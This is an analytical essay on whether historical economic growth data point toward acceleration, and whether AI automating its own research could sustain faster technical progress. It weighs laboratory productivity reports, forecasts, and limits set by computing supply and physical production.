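Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC. Roodman calculated his figure for 10,000 BC by multiplying an estimated four million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Kremer and Hanson rely on many of the same population estimates, which come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally made numbers up. The three analyses are far from independent, so their agreement adds little.

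Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that such figures are too unreliable to support the claim of a steady acceleration over thousands of years. In Kremer's table, for example, population rises from 170 million in the year 1 to 265 million in 1000. If the first number is wrong by a factor of two, population may have tripled or fallen by a fifth. A commenter on Garfinkel's post, apparently Roodman, concedes that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal debate.

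Kremer partly answers this by pointing out that random errors would hide the pattern he found and could not easily create it. If an estimate for some date is too low by chance, growth after that date will look too fast, so small populations will tend to appear with high growth rates. This is a good defence of the claim that growth sped up, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps.

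Faster growth is overdue if past growth followed a smooth curve. But if growth came in separate eras, forecasters can predict the next jump only from two or three earlier ones, which are too few to estimate a rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear how much weight to give the long acceleration compared with the recent stagnation.

### Why the acceleration stopped

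The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 1. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of these ending in 1975. But the following doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer.

The population growth rate peaked a little earlier, at about 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and has since fallen by more than half. If Kremer's relationship had continued, today's population of 8 billion would be growing by over 4 percent a year.

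Kremer's full model includes this reversal. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, incomes rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, perhaps because their time is worth more or because they spend more on each child's education. Better technology then no longer leads to more inventors, which breaks the feedback that drove the acceleration.

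Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this explains the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the last 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the same point and adds that if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population.

This explanation weakens the case for projecting the old curve, because the curve depended on the number of researchers rising with technology, and that has stopped. But it also implies that the acceleration would start again if that growth resumed. This could happen, regardless of how many children people have, if machines can do research and better technology makes it possible to build or run more of them.

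### An equation for ideas

Economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation that Kremer took from Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ shows how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as when engineers design chips on computers, and negative if people find the easy ideas first.

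Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1 and research effort stays constant, growth gradually slows toward zero as technology improves. Keeping growth steady takes ever more researchers. Using rough modern figures, Kremer estimated λ at 1.2 and φ at 0.4. With those values, research effort that grows by 1 percent a year sustains technical progress of 1.2 × 1 / (1 − 0.4), or 2 percent a year.

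Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that sustaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their data cover 1971 to 2014, or about 21 doublings at one every two years, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

The 18-fold rise, often cited as evidence against runaway progress, is weaker evidence than it seems. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown much faster than the 14 percent needed, and progress would have sped up. Effort didn't grow that fast because people still had to do most of the thinking, and more transistors did not mean more researchers.

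The figures for the whole economy are less favourable. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Gordon estimates that TFP rose less than threefold between 1930 and 2014, so each doubling of TFP came with about an eightfold increase in research effort, and growth still slowed.

### When machines supply the research

Suppose now that AI does the research and that research effort rises in proportion to technology. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation gives

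dA/dt = δ × A^(λ + φ)

Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ + φ − 1), so growth accelerates only if λ + φ is above 1. At 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last. At 0.8, it takes 15 percent more. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| λ + φ | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
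| 1.0 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 20 years | 4 years |

At 1.2, technology would reach infinity in less than eight years, so the equation must fail before then. At 0.8, progress slows continually, yet technology still improves a thousandfold in 20 years. A weak loop can begin with a surge. If λ is 0.5 and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, progress at first runs about three times as fast, then slows. A sudden speed-up at an AI laboratory would therefore not show that the loop can sustain itself.

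In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Under the equation, such an explosion follows only if returns to research are high enough. Full automation of research is compatible with any of the three rows above.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI software. Recursive self-improvement means AI contributing to its own development. Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computation. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700, halving about every nine months.

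If progress has been steady, λ and φ need not be known separately. Steady growth requires λ times the growth of effort to equal (1 − φ) times the growth of technology. The return to research, λ/(1 − φ), is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. As long as φ is below 1, this ratio is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is. The figures above give the following approximate returns:

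| Technology | Return to research | If effort rises in proportion to the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 5 | Progress speeds up |
| AI algorithms | 1 | Progress stays steady |
| American TFP | ⅓ | Progress slows |

The middle figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year. It is very uncertain because the estimates they collect for algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples each year, those rates imply returns from about 0.4, which is below the critical value, to about 2, which is above it.

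### What the laboratories report

The loop also requires better AI to raise research effort, whatever the return to research. Leading laboratories say this is happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from writing code by hand in 2021 to using chatbots for short passages, and then to agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company says its Claude models now write 80 percent of its code, up from less than 5 percent before it released its coding agent in early 2025. The company also says code output per person has risen eightfold.

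These figures measure activity more than progress. An engineer with an AI agent may merge eight times as many lines because the agent writes longer programs or because small changes now take less effort. In earlier evidence from software companies, coding activity also rose by far more than releases did. Laboratories also have a commercial reason to publish impressive numbers.

In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. When METR surveyed technical workers more widely, their estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People can misjudge their own speed badly. In a METR experiment in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but the programmers thought the tools had sped them up.

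Anthropic compared the choices its models and researchers made about what to do next in AI projects. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. On well-defined optimisation problems, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work, but they still often failed at complex debugging. A computer can score solutions to an optimisation problem, but in much research the hard part is deciding what is worth measuring.

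Spending is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. A company that spends this much on the tools probably finds them useful, although its researchers may also use them freely because they don't pay the bill.

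### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence in a rough calculation. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself as long as those 4.5 points at least double research effort, so each point would have to increase research effort by about 15 percent.

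They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, the best Claude models gained 16 points. If AI did not help researchers at the start and quadrupled their productivity by the end, each point multiplied productivity by the sixteenth root of 4, or about 1.09, which is a gain of 9 percent. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by a little under half. On this estimate, AI is speeding up its own development, but progress would slow if computation and human staff stopped growing.

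Other assumptions can change the answer. If AI only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, each point added about 4 percent. But if the fourfold gain came entirely in the last eight points, when coding agents became much better, each of those points added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising. The threshold is also uncertain, and would fall to about 7 percent if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold. Even the average figure would then exceed it.

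They also suggest estimating the effect from budgets. In a simple model, the extra research effort per point equals the share of research spending used to run AI, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15 percent, a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. Spending $600 a day is about $150,000 per working year, which is probably much less than a leading laboratory spends on a researcher's pay and experiments. By this measure, the loop is still far from sustaining itself, though the multiplier comes from a 2023 study of older models.

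METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calculation a very loose first draft. They find no overwhelming reason to expect an acceleration to fade, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid one. METR's inside assessment of Anthropic does not settle the matter, because progress could stay fast for another year even if the loop cannot sustain itself.

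The time horizon's doubling time has shrunk, as it would if the feedback loop were strengthening. But laboratories also spent much more on training over the same period, and the loop can sustain itself only if progress would keep speeding up without such increases. Outsiders could judge this better if laboratories published how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and how that division changes.

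Forecasters differ partly because they predict different things. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in effective compute, which combines computation with better algorithms. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. His forecast could be compatible with the lower ones, because an AI might do all the research and still find improvements at about the old pace.

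### Experiments and computing supply

Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI suddenly provided a hundred times as many researchers, they would have to share the same chips, and most might be left waiting to run their experiments.

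Advocates can reply that better researchers choose better experiments, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. The second reply fails if experiments have to grow along with the models, since results from small models don't always hold for large ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace experimental computing, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

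Better algorithms may also depend on larger computers to be useful. One study found that algorithmic efficiency had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which improving algorithms beyond a level set by the available computation has no effect until more chips arrive. But they note that developers have been expanding computation rapidly, which gave them good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for and find methods that work well at smaller scale.

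AI may also be making the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps people pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches fills many baskets on the first day and few afterwards. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half the computation, and that AI can improve only one. Even if that step came to need no computation, overall efficiency would only double. A taller robot could reach more apples, so continued gains depend largely on whether each new model can solve problems that the last one could not.

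Even a self-sustaining cycle of software improvement might not transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most work requires. Programs that make other programs faster could improve at an accelerating rate while AI remained poor at tasks for which there is little data or no quick test of success. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though it could yield an advance, such as a method for learning from very few examples, that also improves the broader abilities.

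More capable AI can also bring in revenue that developers use to buy more chips and data, which improve the next models. This loop runs through the wider economy and does not require AI to do research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. So far, investors have funded much of this growth because they expect future revenue, and they may stop if that revenue does not arrive.

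### Physical production

Chips and data centres come from the physical economy, which grows much more slowly than AI software improves. A chip factory takes years to build. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Hanson observes that activities often grow faster than the economy around them but almost always slow down once its size limits them. He says a faster activity has only very rarely changed the economy so much that everything else began to grow at its pace.

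For AI to do this, machines would have to build more machines, along with the mines, power stations and factories that supply them. An economy that doubled every two weeks would have to double all of these just as fast. Physics does not rule out such rapid copying. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in about two days using sunlight, water and a few nutrients. But nobody has built a factory that makes most of its own parts, and the algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues measure is weak evidence of how soon anyone could.
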